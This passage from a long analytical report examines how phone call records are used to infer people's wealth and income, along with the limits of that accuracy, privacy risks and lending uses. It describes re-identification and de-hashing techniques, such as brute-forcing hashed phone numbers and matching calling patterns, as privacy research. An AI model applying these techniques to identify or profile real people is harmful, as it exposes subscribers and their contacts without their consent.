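To see which records matter most, the researchers predicted the asset index from one kind of data at a time:

| Data | Correlation | Countries with such data |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 0.11 to 0.52 | All four |
| Movement between towers | 0.05 to 0.52 | All four |
| Mobile money | 0.06 to 0.33 | Malawi, Togo |
| Top-ups | 0.09 to 0.32 | Afghanistan, Malawi |
| Mobile internet use | −0.01 to 0.14 | Afghanistan, Malawi |

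Predictions from calls alone were nearly as accurate as predictions from all the data combined. The comparison puts top-ups and internet use at some disadvantage, because those records came only from the two countries where predictions were worst overall. Internet use still looks weak, since its best result was 0.14, while a model with all the data reached 0.42 in Malawi.

Location alone also did poorly, at 0.07 to 0.14, though it had reached 0.42 for consumption in the earlier Togo study. The difference may be due to the features used, since the earlier study used the share of each person's calls in every prefecture and the newer one used only the region of their most-used towers.

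The researchers then varied the number of people in the training data from 10 to 5,000. Accuracy rose quickly up to 1,000 or 2,000 people, then more slowly up to at least 4,500. A survey of about a thousand people is therefore enough to build a usable model, so a phone company or a research team with a modest budget could use the method.

### Why similar people are harder to rank

The national samples from Togo and Côte d'Ivoire still gave much better predictions than the samples from Malawi and Afghanistan when the number of training users was equal. Aiken and colleagues suspected that the mix of people in the samples explained the difference, and tested this within the two national samples. For the asset index, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for everyone, 0.33 to 0.51 for urban residents only and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural residents only.

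Part of this drop occurs because wealth varies less within the countryside than across the whole country. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with wealth nationally, so they explain 36% of the variation and leave 64% unexplained. If half of the explained variation is the gap between city and countryside, then within the countryside the model explains only 18 of the remaining 82 points. The correlation falls to √(18/82), or about 0.47, even though the model's errors are the same size as before.

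Predictions are less accurate among the poor. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, predicted wealth for 1,129 people in Haiti with a rank correlation of 0.37 overall, but only 0.06 within the poorest third and 0.21 within the richest third. The model could often distinguish rich households from poor ones but could hardly distinguish poor households from each other.

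The Rwandan model was also weak at identifying the very poorest people. If true and predicted wealth both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 would imply an AUC of about 0.83 for picking out the poorest quarter and about 0.88 for the poorest twentieth. Blumenstock and colleagues obtained 0.81 for the poorest quarter but only 0.72 for the poorest twentieth. Only about 43 of their respondents were in the poorest twentieth, so the model had few examples to learn from. An asset index also separates the poorest people badly, because everyone who owns nothing on its list gets much the same score.

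A model trained in one country does very badly in another. In *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (2018), Blumenstock trained one model on the Rwandan respondents and another on 1,234 Afghan men. With simpler features than in the original study, the Rwandan model accounted for 33% of the variation in wealth among Rwandans, and the Afghan model did about as well among Afghans. When each model was applied to the other country, they accounted for 5% and 7%. One possible reason, according to Blumenstock, is that calling customs differ. In many places, people ask a richer acquaintance to call them back by ringing and hanging up before the other person answers. Someone who receives many of these missed calls is probably well off, but only where that custom exists.

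### From a correlation to errors about individuals

To see what a correlation r means for one person, assume again that predicted and true wealth follow bell curves, and measure both in standard deviations from the mean. Then

true wealth = r × prediction + √(1 − r²) × whatever the model misses

Plot each person's prediction against the part the model misses, and the points spread evenly in every direction around the centre. The model puts a person on the wrong side of the median if the prediction is positive and the true wealth negative, or the reverse. Those people lie in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), which together make up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The share on the correct side is therefore

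1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Correct side of the median | Typical error, relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Income, best result of the 2026 study | 51% | 100% |
| 0.20 | Asset index, Afghanistan | 56% | 98% |
| 0.42 | Asset index, Malawi | 64% | 91% |
| 0.59 | Asset index, Togo | 70% | 81% |
| 0.68 | Asset index, Rwanda | 74% | 73% |

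For telling whether someone is above or below the median, the income model is no more useful than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. The best wealth model gets about three people in four right, and many of its mistakes are about people close to the median, for whom the error matters little. But individual estimates are imprecise. If the Rwandan model predicts that someone is exactly average, the 95% range for that person's true position runs from the 8th to the 92nd percentile.

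### Why reported income was almost unpredictable

The failure to predict income from call records in Malawi and Togo is puzzling, because Fixman and colleagues could partly do so in Mexico. Their income data came from a bank, while the data for Malawi and Togo came from surveys. In Malawi, interviewers asked one question about the household's total income in the previous month. In Togo, the researchers added up reported earnings from sources such as wages and farm sales.

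People may forget or misstate what they earned. If such errors are random, they reduce the correlation in a known way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(real share of the variation in reported income)

For errors to turn a correlation of 0.5 into 0.03, the real share would have to be below half a percent. Ordinary forgetfulness is unlikely to be that bad, but a few enormous or mistyped incomes could badly distort the result, because Pearson's correlation gives extreme values great weight. For consumption, Aiken and colleagues limited the effect of extreme values by taking logarithms, and they also divided consumption by household size. Their appendix describes neither step for income. They also calculated Spearman's correlation, which extreme values would affect less, but they give only Pearson's in the main results.

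Irregular earnings add to the problem. A farmer may earn most of the year's income in the month after the harvest but use the phone in much the same way all year. If monthly income is the sum of a steady part and a random part with equal variance, a model with a correlation of 0.5 with steady income would have a correlation of 0.35 with one month's income and 0.46 with a six-month average. The Mexican bank data were six-month averages.

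The Mexican models could also use the incomes of people's contacts, which were not available to the African models. Without those incomes, the best accuracy in Mexico fell from 71% to 58%, roughly equivalent by the formula above to a drop in correlation from about 0.62 to 0.25. So the contacts' incomes explain much, but not all, of the gap between Mexico and the African countries.

The people studied were also different. Everyone with a known income in the Mexican data had a bank account, and many probably had a regular salary. Fixman and colleagues had also removed the lowest incomes and the top 1%, which eliminated most outliers.

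Reported income is sometimes easier to predict. Sundsøy and colleagues also took household income from a survey and reached an AUC of 0.72 with hand-made features. They had about 80,000 respondents, nearly 15 times as many as in Malawi, and they sorted people into only two groups, so a few huge incomes could not distort the result. The near-zero correlations in Malawi and Togo are therefore probably due more to how the surveys measured income and how the analysts scored the predictions than to a general limit of phone data.

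### Lasting wealth and sudden changes

Phone data seem better at capturing a household's long-term position than its current finances. In the World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, Aiken and colleagues recommend using the data to find the chronically poor but report less success with short-term income or temporary food shortages. Blumenstock had warned in 2018 that phone use might reflect permanent income (roughly what a person can expect to earn over the long run) and miss sudden losses.

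Two experiments with cash payments support this. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) studied a randomised trial of Togo's pandemic aid. Survey answers indicated that the money improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic status, but estimates from phone data did not show similar gains. *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction and impact evaluation* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) found that surveys in Haiti detected a significant rise in household spending after an emergency payment, while phone-based predictions did not. The models were also much less accurate for spending than for wealth, particularly among the eligible rural communities, which were fairly similar to one another.

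A better algorithm may not help a model detect sudden changes in poverty. World Bank researchers describe the same difficulty in models that estimate poverty from survey answers about housing, education and possessions. These barely change when a crisis hits, so a model that relies on them predicts little change in poverty, whatever its design. Call records could in principle detect such changes better because phone use can change within days, but someone who loses a job may keep calling the same people from the same places.

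When a model is trained on an asset index, the "income" it infers is an estimate of wealth. It may correctly place a newly unemployed engineer among the wealthy, but that estimate could be a badly misleading guide to what the engineer can afford this month.

### How models age

Even a model that predicts lasting wealth can go out of date. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, first presented in 2023 and published in 2025) distinguishes "data decay", in which the information about a household is old, from "model decay", in which the link between that information and poverty has changed.

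The evidence comes from household surveys in six countries, not phone data. In those surveys, the accuracy of proxy means tests, which estimate poverty from a short list of household characteristics, fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year. Governments typically update the tests every five to eight years. If the decline were steady, a test would lose about 8 to 15 points before it was replaced.

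Data decay is easy to fix because the operator collects new phone records every day, but fixing model decay requires a new survey. The Togo study compared the two using 7,064 people who had phone records in both 2019 and 2020. A model trained on the 2018–19 survey did worse than one trained on the 2020 survey, and worse still when its phone records were old too. With the data roughly 18 months out of date, accuracy at finding the poorest 29% fell by 4 to 6% and precision by 10 to 14%. Of the numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network a year earlier, so the old records provided no estimate for them.

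Age may not be the only reason for these losses. The older survey covered the whole country in person, and the newer one reached people in the poorest areas by phone. The pandemic also began between the two surveys, and may have changed both people's wealth and their phone use.

The Haitian study avoids some of these problems by following the same 505 people from 2018 to 2021. It compares three models:

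| Survey used for training | Wealth predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.438 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 0.366 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.318 |

The table shows that the model trained on the second survey did worse than the old one, but the abstract by Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues describes the old model as 15 to 30% worse. They present the fall from 0.438 to 0.366 as evidence of model decay, but if the old model had simply become outdated, retraining should have helped.

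The old model may have had an unfair advantage because it learned from the same 505 people the researchers later tested it on. With so few people, the difference between 0.366 and 0.318 could also be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that wealth in 2021 was harder to predict from call records, whichever survey the model learned from.

Households' wealth rankings had also shifted. Only 41% of the households in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still there in 2021. Some households had really moved up or down, while others may have changed rank because the same possessions no longer indicated the same wealth.

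Replacing old data does not always help. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) followed Colombian households through the 2020 economic crisis and found that updating the data in a proxy means test did not improve social welfare. An ageing model built on phone data may also still be better than the alternative. In Rwanda, predictions from 2009 phone data matched the distribution of wealth in 2010 more closely than the previous government survey, from 2007, did.

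### When conversations move to messaging apps

Internet messaging could make models outdated sooner. When two people talk over WhatsApp, the operator can record how much data each phone used, when and through which tower, but not who talked to whom. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues point out that the data therefore omit the direction and frequency of contact and the number of different contacts.

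This change can make a model trained on older records predict a change in wealth that hasn't happened. Elena's invented score, a 55% probability of a high income, depended on 47 minutes of calls to two high earners. If she moves those calls to an app, her score falls to 23%, although she earns as much as before. People with smartphones and good data plans can switch most easily, so the model may underestimate the incomes of better-off people in particular.

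The Beta method has the same weakness. Sofía's 30 calls to high earners and 10 to low earners put her in the high-income group. If she made 90% of each kind through an app, the operator would see only three calls to high earners and one to a low earner. Her record would then match Pablo's, and the method would label her "low".

Retraining on recent surveys can correct a model that still treats few calls as a sign of low income, but it can't recover links between people that are missing from the call records. This matters most for methods that rely on contacts' incomes. The remaining calls may also be less informative if people talk to friends through apps and mostly call banks, clinics and delivery drivers.

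The size of the effect is unclear. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues suggest that messaging apps contributed to the decline in Haiti, but they had not yet tested this. The average entropy of people's weekday call contacts fell from 3.16 to 3.00 between the first and last periods. This would fit with some conversations moving elsewhere, but the pandemic could also have caused it. The richest third still had more diverse contacts than the poorest third (3.25 versus 2.83), so the feature kept some predictive value.

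Internet records are not an adequate replacement so far, because their correlations with the asset index range from −0.01 to 0.14. They may still help when combined with other data. In the Haitian model trained on the 2021 survey, the decision trees used the number of mobile data transactions more often than any other feature.

Call records are still useful. The correlations of 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.42 in Malawi come from 2023 and 2024, when messaging apps were already widespread in much of the world. This may be partly because, in the best case, movement between towers predicted wealth almost as well as calls did. A phone has to connect to a tower to send a WhatsApp message over the mobile network, so the operator can still follow where its owner goes.

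## What the inference does to privacy

People usually protect their privacy by choosing what to disclose and to whom. Someone who doesn't want the phone company to know their salary can choose not to mention it. Income inference weakens this control because the estimate comes from records that subscribers can't avoid creating and, in the more accurate methods, from what other people have told their bank.

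### Exposure through contacts

The Beta method put Sofía in the high-income group because 30 of her 40 calls went to high earners. She told nobody her income, but the people she called had accounts at a bank that matched its files with the phone operator's. If Sofía isn't a client, the bank has no file on her to delete, and she can't remove the evidence used to infer her income.

A bank doesn't need many clients to reach most phone users this way. If a share p of people are clients and a user has n contacts, the chance that at least one contact is a client is

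1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that each contact is a client independently of the others. With 24 contacts, about the average in the Mexican operator's full graph, the chance is 38% if the bank serves 2% of people, 71% if it serves 5% and 92% if it serves 10%. The true figures are probably lower for people without bank accounts, whose contacts often have none either. One labelled contact is also weak evidence. Still, Brea and colleagues estimated ages across a whole network with one known age for every 140 users.

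The estimate can also reveal a contact's income group. Suppose Ximena makes ten calls to Hugo and none to any other client of the bank. Her score in the Beta method is 0.76 if Hugo has a high income and 0.005 if he has a low one. Anyone who sees her score and knows that Hugo is the only client she calls can work out his income group.

### People who are not customers

Changing phone companies doesn't prevent the inference either. When customers of two operators call each other, both companies log the call. The Mexican records that Leo and colleagues used covered 111.7 million phone users, including customers of other operators, who each had their own code.

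*Prediction of Telephone User Attributes Based on Network Neighborhood Information* (Herrera-Yagüe and Zufiria, 2012) examined what an operator could learn about people who are not its customers. The study used 14 weeks of calls and texts from Orange in Spain, along with the age and gender of 8 million users. Orange owned 20% of the country's mobile lines. The paper calls a non-subscriber an "opaque node" because the operator can see that person's calls with its customers but has no customer file on that person.

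They began by predicting a person's age and gender from a single link, using the calls and texts on it and the age and gender of the person at the other end. Then they combined the predictions from all of the person's links and added features of the ego network, such as how many of the contacts talk to each other. The best results were:

| Information used | Gender correct | Age group correct (out of six) |
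|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50% | 17% |
| Calls and texts on one link | 55% | 24% |
| The same, plus the contact's age and gender | 60.5% | 41% |
| All links and the ego network | 65% | 51% |

For age, the largest gain came from knowing the contact's age. The researchers tested the final step on 5,670 of Orange's own subscribers, whose details they withheld from the model. People who don't subscribe to Orange probably have fewer contacts on its network, since friends and families often share an operator, so the model may be less accurate for them.

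*Prepaid or Postpaid?* (2017) addresses the similar problem of determining whether another operator's customer pays in advance or by monthly bill. Neither study estimated income. But the Beta method would work unchanged on other operators' customers, because it only needs their calls to people whose incomes are known.

### Recovering the number behind a code

Leo and colleagues write that the scrambled codes in their data make it "impossible" to identify anyone. The bank and the operator scrambled the phone numbers and matched the records themselves, so the researchers never handled the numbers. Whether such codes would stop a determined attacker depends on how the companies made them.

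An attacker can recover phone numbers from their hashed codes, even though a good hash function is practically impossible to reverse. Phone numbers are short and follow public numbering plans, so the attacker can hash every possible number and look for each code among the results. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, counted about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide and tried all of them in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 506 million possible US numbers would take less than a second.

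A company can prevent this by mixing a secret key, a long random string, into each number before hashing it. The attacker then has to guess the key too, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. But the key doesn't protect the numbers from anyone who holds it. A bank and an operator that match customers by keyed hashes must use the same key, so either could decode a file made with it.

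A code can also do harm without anyone reversing it, because it always stands for the same person. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed phone numbers as anonymous. One of their examples was the agency's allegation that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent Facebook hashed email addresses, from which Facebook learned who was seeking therapy.

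An attacker who has a phone number can often find its owner easily. For *MetaPhone* (2013), Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler collected call logs from volunteers through an Android app and drew 5,000 numbers from them at random. They matched 27% of the numbers using three free directories (Yelp, Google Places and Facebook). For a separate sample of 100 numbers, they also used a cheap commercial database and less than an hour of Google searches, and matched 91.

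In their final study, published in 2016, Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell identified 82% of the numbers they tried to match, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). Many of the matches were businesses, which want people to find their numbers, so the rate for private individuals may be lower.

### Recognising a calling pattern

Even if a company destroys the phone numbers, an attacker may recognise people by how they communicate. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested this on 43,606 subscribers of one operator. The records covered 35 weeks and included the time, type and direction of each call or text, and the length of each call, but no names or cell towers.

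The first 15 weeks served as the pseudonymised dataset. The imagined attacker also had one later week of a known target's records, under different codes, and tried to find that person in the dataset.

A graph neural network turned each person's week into a list of numbers, starting from features that *bandicoot* computes. In training, the network received two weeks from one person, h and h⁺, and one from somebody else, h⁻. It learned to minimise

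max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two lists. The result is zero only when the same person's two weeks are closer together than the weeks of different people, by at least the margin λ. The attacker then picks the person in the dataset whose list is nearest to the target's.

| What the attacker has on the target | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| One week of calls and texts with direct contacts | 14.7% |
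| The same, plus the contacts' own calls and texts (two steps) | 52.4% |
| Three steps | 56.7% |
| Two steps, but from 20 weeks after the dataset | 24.3% |
| Two steps, over 16 weeks | 66.0% |

A random guess would be right 0.002% of the time, and a method from 2014 identified 0.3% of people on the same task. A dataset that was reasonably safe when a company released it may therefore become unsafe as methods improve. The attack doesn't depend on a huge amount of data about each target, since the two-step network for one week contained only about 17 people on average.

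The attack works only if the attacker knows that the target is in the dataset and already has some of the target's records. Somebody who copied the call log from a partner's phone would have only the partner's direct contacts and would succeed about one time in seven.

Two-step records are harder to get, but intelligence agencies can get them. US rules let the National Security Agency examine the records of everyone within two steps of a suspect, which could include about 25,000 people for one starting number, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

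A company that receives the same customers' records every month under new codes could also link each customer's records across months. If one of those files contained bank incomes, each correct match would attach that person's income to their records from other months. Creţu and colleagues found that accuracy falls only slowly as the dataset grows, but their dataset was tiny compared with the Mexican graph of over 100 million users.

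### Tower records without names

The tower lists that Sundsøy and colleagues gave their neural network protect privacy better than a communication graph in some ways. Each list covers a single subscriber, so it doesn't expose that person's contacts or the customers of other operators. The attack by Creţu and colleagues, which needs a graph, would not work on these lists.

But the lists show where a person lives and works, and a few places can be enough to single someone out. Noriega-Campero, Rutherford and colleagues (2018) report in *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* that four points, each an approximate place and time, single out 95% of people in tower data on 1.5 million subscribers.

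The lists leave out times, which makes people harder to single out. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018) may be a closer comparison, because its data are also long lists without times. It covers the apps that 3.5 million people used over a year. Four apps chosen at random from a person's list singled out 21.8% of people, but the four least popular singled out 91.2%. Rarely used towers probably also single people out more often than busy ones. Thousands of people pass the tower at a central station, but very few subscribers use both a particular suburban tower and the one in a remote village where their parents live.

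The 8,100 towers in that study can also be combined into about 33 million different pairs and 89 billion sets of three. People don't choose their places at random, so many share the common combinations, but knowing three of someone's regular places is often enough for an attacker to identify that person.

Barth-Jones (2015) objects to studies of mobile and credit card data on the grounds that a person can be unique in a file without being identified. If the file covers a small part of the population, several people outside it may have the same pattern as that person, and an attacker can't tell which of them the record describes. *No silver bullet de identification* disputes critics who play down the four-point result because the researchers didn't name anyone, and maintains that no known method effectively anonymises location data.

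The objection is a good one for a research extract covering a few percent of customers. It is much weaker for an operator's complete records, because an attacker who knows which company the target uses also knows that the target is in the file. Tower lists therefore do little to protect the subscriber, although they do protect the subscriber's contacts.

### From a call log to a financial profile

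Defenders of mass surveillance often argue that metadata is less private than the content of a call. According to *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, this argument is at least partly flawed because machine learning can reveal sensitive content from patterns in the metadata.

Some conclusions don't require machine learning. Mayer and Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*, looked up the numbers in the call logs of 546 volunteers. Of these volunteers, 40% had been in touch with a financial service and 10% with a recruitment or job placement firm. One had spoken with cardiologists and called a hotline for a heart monitor, and public sources confirmed that this volunteer had a heart condition. Among 15 people who had stated their religion, the religious organisation they called most matched that religion for 11.

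Calls to recruiters could also hint that someone has lost their job, which models trained on lasting wealth tend to miss. But identifying those calls requires real phone numbers, so replacing the numbers with codes made with a secret key would prevent it.

Thieves have obtained call records with real phone numbers. In July 2024 the US operator AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, mostly from May to October 2022. The files listed the numbers each customer had been in touch with, including numbers at other companies, how often they were in touch, and the total call time. Some records also identified cell towers. The files didn't include names or the content of calls or texts.

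Those totals are most of what an analyst needs to compute Ring 1 features. The thief could learn little about income from these features without also having a bank's client file.

Thieves can more easily turn location data into a rough financial profile by looking up housing prices near a person's home. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data, collected through thousands of apps, from the data broker Gravy Analytics (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*).

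In their own study, Radway and colleagues used language models, which can guess at someone's finances without first being trained on users whose finances are known. They built an app called Priva-See, which 465 people in the US installed. The app uploaded each person's contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos, but no call logs. Two openly available models from Meta's Llama family then made five inferences about each person, who rated them for accuracy.

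Finances were the second most common subject after location, with 17.4% of the inferences. Across all subjects, participants rated 49% of the inferences accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. Some inferences were vague enough to fit many people, such as one about a homeowner with a "moderate to high income level", so the ratings may overstate the system's accuracy.

Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, making up a third of all inaccuracies. For example, the models would infer that a person was well off because they lived in a well-off area. This is the same mistake as inferring an individual's wealth from a district average. It may have happened especially often here because 29% of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of the US population.

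Priva-See shows that a company with access to a phone can produce a financial profile without a bank's file or a survey. The contacts list also brings in other people, and about a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them". Priva-See doesn't show that a language model could infer income from call records, which contain far less than a calendar and a photo album.

### Can a guess violate privacy?

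People can agree on how companies estimate incomes and how often the estimates are wrong, but still disagree about whether an estimate violates anyone's privacy.

One view is that learning a general pattern wrongs no one. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer in their textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). The finding may lead an insurer to expect higher costs from a smoker. But the study would have reached the same result without that smoker's data, so it didn't leak anything about them. Differential privacy, a technical standard that a later section explains, turns this comparison into a mathematical test.

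By this reasoning, the survey of 856 Rwandans showed which calling habits go with wealth without violating the privacy of the other 1.5 million subscribers. That seems right for the survey and the training of the model, but it doesn't cover running the model on a particular subscriber's records. A company can't estimate Elena's income without looking at her call records, just as an insurer can't apply the finding about cancer to a person without knowing whether that person smokes.

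The argument also applies poorly to methods that use contacts' incomes. Ximena's score depends on the income of one man, Hugo, which is information about him and not a general pattern. Even someone who accepts Dwork and Roth's comparison should therefore count it as a leak of Hugo's information if the score is disclosed.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it, a view she calls contextual integrity. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is passed on. For example, a patient expects a doctor to give a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even if the employer would keep it secret.

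On this account, joining a bank's files to an operator's is suspect whether or not the inferences drawn from them are correct. Customers told the bank their income to get an account, and the operator logged their calls to bill them. Few would expect either company to combine the two to rate the people those customers call.

One objection is that nobody passed on Elena's income, because nobody had it. If an operator uses only its own records, no information leaves the company. People also draw conclusions about each other's money all the time. A shopkeeper who guesses from a customer's shoes that the customer is rich has hardly violated anyone's privacy.

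A defender of Nissenbaum's account can answer that the customer chose to wear the shoes in public and knows others can see them. Elena doesn't display her call log, and she can't easily tell what it suggests about her. The norms of a phone service can also limit how the operator uses the records, as well as who receives them.

This answer is persuasive for a secret use such as scoring customers for advertising, but it relies on people having settled expectations. If operators scored everyone for long enough, people might come to expect it, and objecting would then require some other reason. Nissenbaum addresses this by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes and values of the setting, but people can easily disagree about that.

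Wrong guesses raise a separate problem. If Pablo earns well and a company infers that he is poor, the company doesn't know his income, so in one sense it is still private. Any resulting harm, such as a refused loan, looks more like unfair treatment than a loss of privacy.

If a company infers Pablo's and Sofía's incomes from their call records in exactly the same way but is right only about Sofía, it seems more sensible to say that it intruded on both of them and also learned something about Sofía. If only correct guesses violated privacy, whether the company wronged someone would depend on luck.

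How much a company learns about a person depends on the model. The best wealth model raises the odds that a person is above the median from even to nearly three to one. The income models from Malawi and Togo reveal practically nothing, though a company using them might believe otherwise.

Participants in Priva-See were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person wrongly labelled a high earner wrote "I am so broke" and worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the label. Another was happy for people to think they earned a lot. The overall link between accuracy and comfort was weak (a rank correlation of 0.26). Volunteers' feelings also can't establish what counts as a violation, but they do undermine the claim that people have no reason to mind a wrong guess.

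Asking for permission would answer some of these objections, but only for the person who gives it. If Elena agreed to let a company estimate her income from her calls, the estimate would still use what Hugo and Inés earn. If she refused, the company could still use her income to estimate theirs.

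## Marketing and lending: who is treated worse

Companies can use an estimate of someone's finances to decide whether to send them an offer, lend them money or charge them more. The best-documented recent cases are in lending, where a phone company can have records on millions of people banks know almost nothing about.

### Who sells the scores

Optasia, a Dubai company, provides small loans and airtime advances through phone operators. Its partners include MTN, Vodacom and Airtel, according to TechCentral (2025). When it listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in November 2025, Optasia (2025) reported more than 120 million active users a month in 38 countries and described its product as "AI-driven affordability assessments".

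In the Philippines, FinScore turns phone operators' data into credit scores for banks, motorcycle financiers and other lenders. In 2026 it added the subscribers of another operator, DITO. By then it had delivered more than 50 million scores, according to BIIA's *FinScore achieves 100% mobile subscriber coverage in the Philippines*.

South Korea's three national operators formed a joint credit-scoring company. Each was to own 26%, with a credit bureau and an insurer sharing the rest, according to Total Telecom's *South Korean telcos form credit assessment JV*. The company launched its score, EQUAL, in November 2024. The score draws on customers' lifestyle patterns, spending and reliability in paying phone bills (TelcoCB's *Empowering Financial Inclusion with Telecom-Based Credit Scoring for the First Time* gives the full list). The online bank K Bank uses it to screen loan applications. Phone-based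 scores can also matter outside lending. In 2021 the operator LG Uplus supplied one to a home appliance rental service, as Koo reported in *If You Pay Your Telecom Bills Well*.

Lenders can also get call histories without going through the phone operator. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) mentions apps such as Tala and Branch, which ask borrowers for permission to read the call history on their phones.

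Call records are only one type of data used to score credit. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), written for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, maps 448 firms that score credit using unconventional data. The most common input was transactions, such as mobile money payments, and call and text metadata were among the others.

### Predicting who will repay

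Björkegren and Grissen studied 7,068 customers of a South American operator who had moved from prepaid to monthly billing, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. Eleven percent defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late with a bill. The researchers tried to predict the defaults from calls and texts made before the switch, typically over 16 weeks, and compared the results with predictions from credit bureau files, which record a person's past debts and payments.

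| Data | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau files | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Phone records, standard models | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Phone records, comparing only customers who switched in the same week | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.64 |

The later period is the more realistic test, because a lender has to predict the future from the past. The standard models lost much of their advantage in that test. Part of their earlier advantage probably came from learning which weeks had more defaults, which is little help in judging individual customers. The later test also used shorter phone histories, so some of the drop may be due to less data.

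Phone records still predicted default better than the bureau files, although many of those files were nearly empty. Among customers with a bureau file, the default rate was 9.7% in the half that the bureau model rated safest and 8.3% in the half that the more conservative phone model rated safest.

Doyle, Herga and colleagues (2019) studied 500,000 customers of another phone company in *Predicting complex user behavior from CDR based social networks*. The 5% of customers their best model flagged as riskiest included 90% of those who stopped paying their phone bill. But only 0.25% of all customers had stopped paying, so about 95 of every 100 people the model flagged had paid as usual. A company might reasonably send a reminder to everyone it flagged, but refusing them all credit would turn away about 20 reliable customers for each defaulter.

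The 90% may also be too high. Doyle and colleagues measured defaults during the same three months as the calls, and the strongest predictor was the number of people a customer texted on 24 December. A customer who had already stopped paying and lost service would have texted nobody that day. The model may therefore have detected some defaults that had already happened. Björkegren and Grissen avoided this problem by using only earlier records.

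### Repayment is not income

A market trader with a small, steady income may repay loans more reliably than a well-paid engineer who has three other loans. In Björkegren and Grissen's sample, how much people used their phones had almost no correlation with repayment (−0.03). Repayment correlated more strongly with the rhythm of customers' daily texting (−0.16) and with whether their daily calls were increasing (0.13).

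Income can be much harder to predict from phone use. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) used twelve measures of calls and texts to predict the monthly income of 1,539 smartphone owners in Kenya. The measures accounted for 2.4% of the variation in income, a correlation of about 0.16, which is enough to place roughly 55% of people on the correct side of the median.

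The two studies took place in different countries, so they don't prove that repayment is generally easier to predict. But a lender with its own repayment records has little need to estimate income first. Some lenders estimate it anyway. In 2022, K Bank's chief risk officer explained in Asia Business Daily's *Credit Evaluation and Loan Decisions Based on IPTV Viewing Time* that the bank could estimate income status from television viewing. If two people had similar credit scores, the bank presumed that the one who watched at regular times and for shorter periods had an income and could repay.

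A lender that uses inferred income as a proxy for repayment may misjudge what a person earns, and may also wrongly assume that someone who earns little won't repay.

### When some groups suffer more of the errors

The most accurate model in the 2018 comparison by Fixman and colleagues was a random forest that used the incomes of people's contacts. It had a recall of 0.716 and a precision of 0.713. In a population of 1,000 high earners and 1,000 low earners, it would classify them like this:

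| | Model's label: high | Model's label: low |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 716 | 284 |
| Low earners | 288 | 712 |

A precision of 71.3% means that 716 of the 1,004 people labeled "high" were high earners and the other 288 were low earners. A bank that offered a credit card only to people with that label would miss 284 high earners.

These errors need not be spread evenly. Suppose that 700 of the high earners have mostly high-earning contacts and the other 300 have mostly low-earning ones. The model might miss 104 of the 700 (15%) and 180 of the 300 (60%), for the same total of 284. Among low earners, it might give a "high" label to 108 of the 700 whose contacts mostly earn little and 180 of the 300 whose contacts mostly earn well, for a total of 288.

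Now apply this model to a minority group in which 80% of high earners and 90% of low earners have mostly low-earning contacts:

| | High earners with a "low" label, per 1,000 | Low earners with a "high" label, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 284 | 288 |
| Minority group | 510 | 199 |

The model now misses more than half of the group's high earners. It also misclassifies fewer of the group's low earners as high earners, an error that works in their favor. The split by contacts is invented, but any model that relies heavily on contacts' incomes will produce some gap of this kind, even if it has no information about who belongs to the group.

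The published results include one gap, which appeared when Fixman and colleagues tested their models on all users, including those with no contact in the bank's file. The best random forest missed 466 of every 1,000 high earners. People whose friends and relatives have no bank account are especially likely to have no contact in that file.

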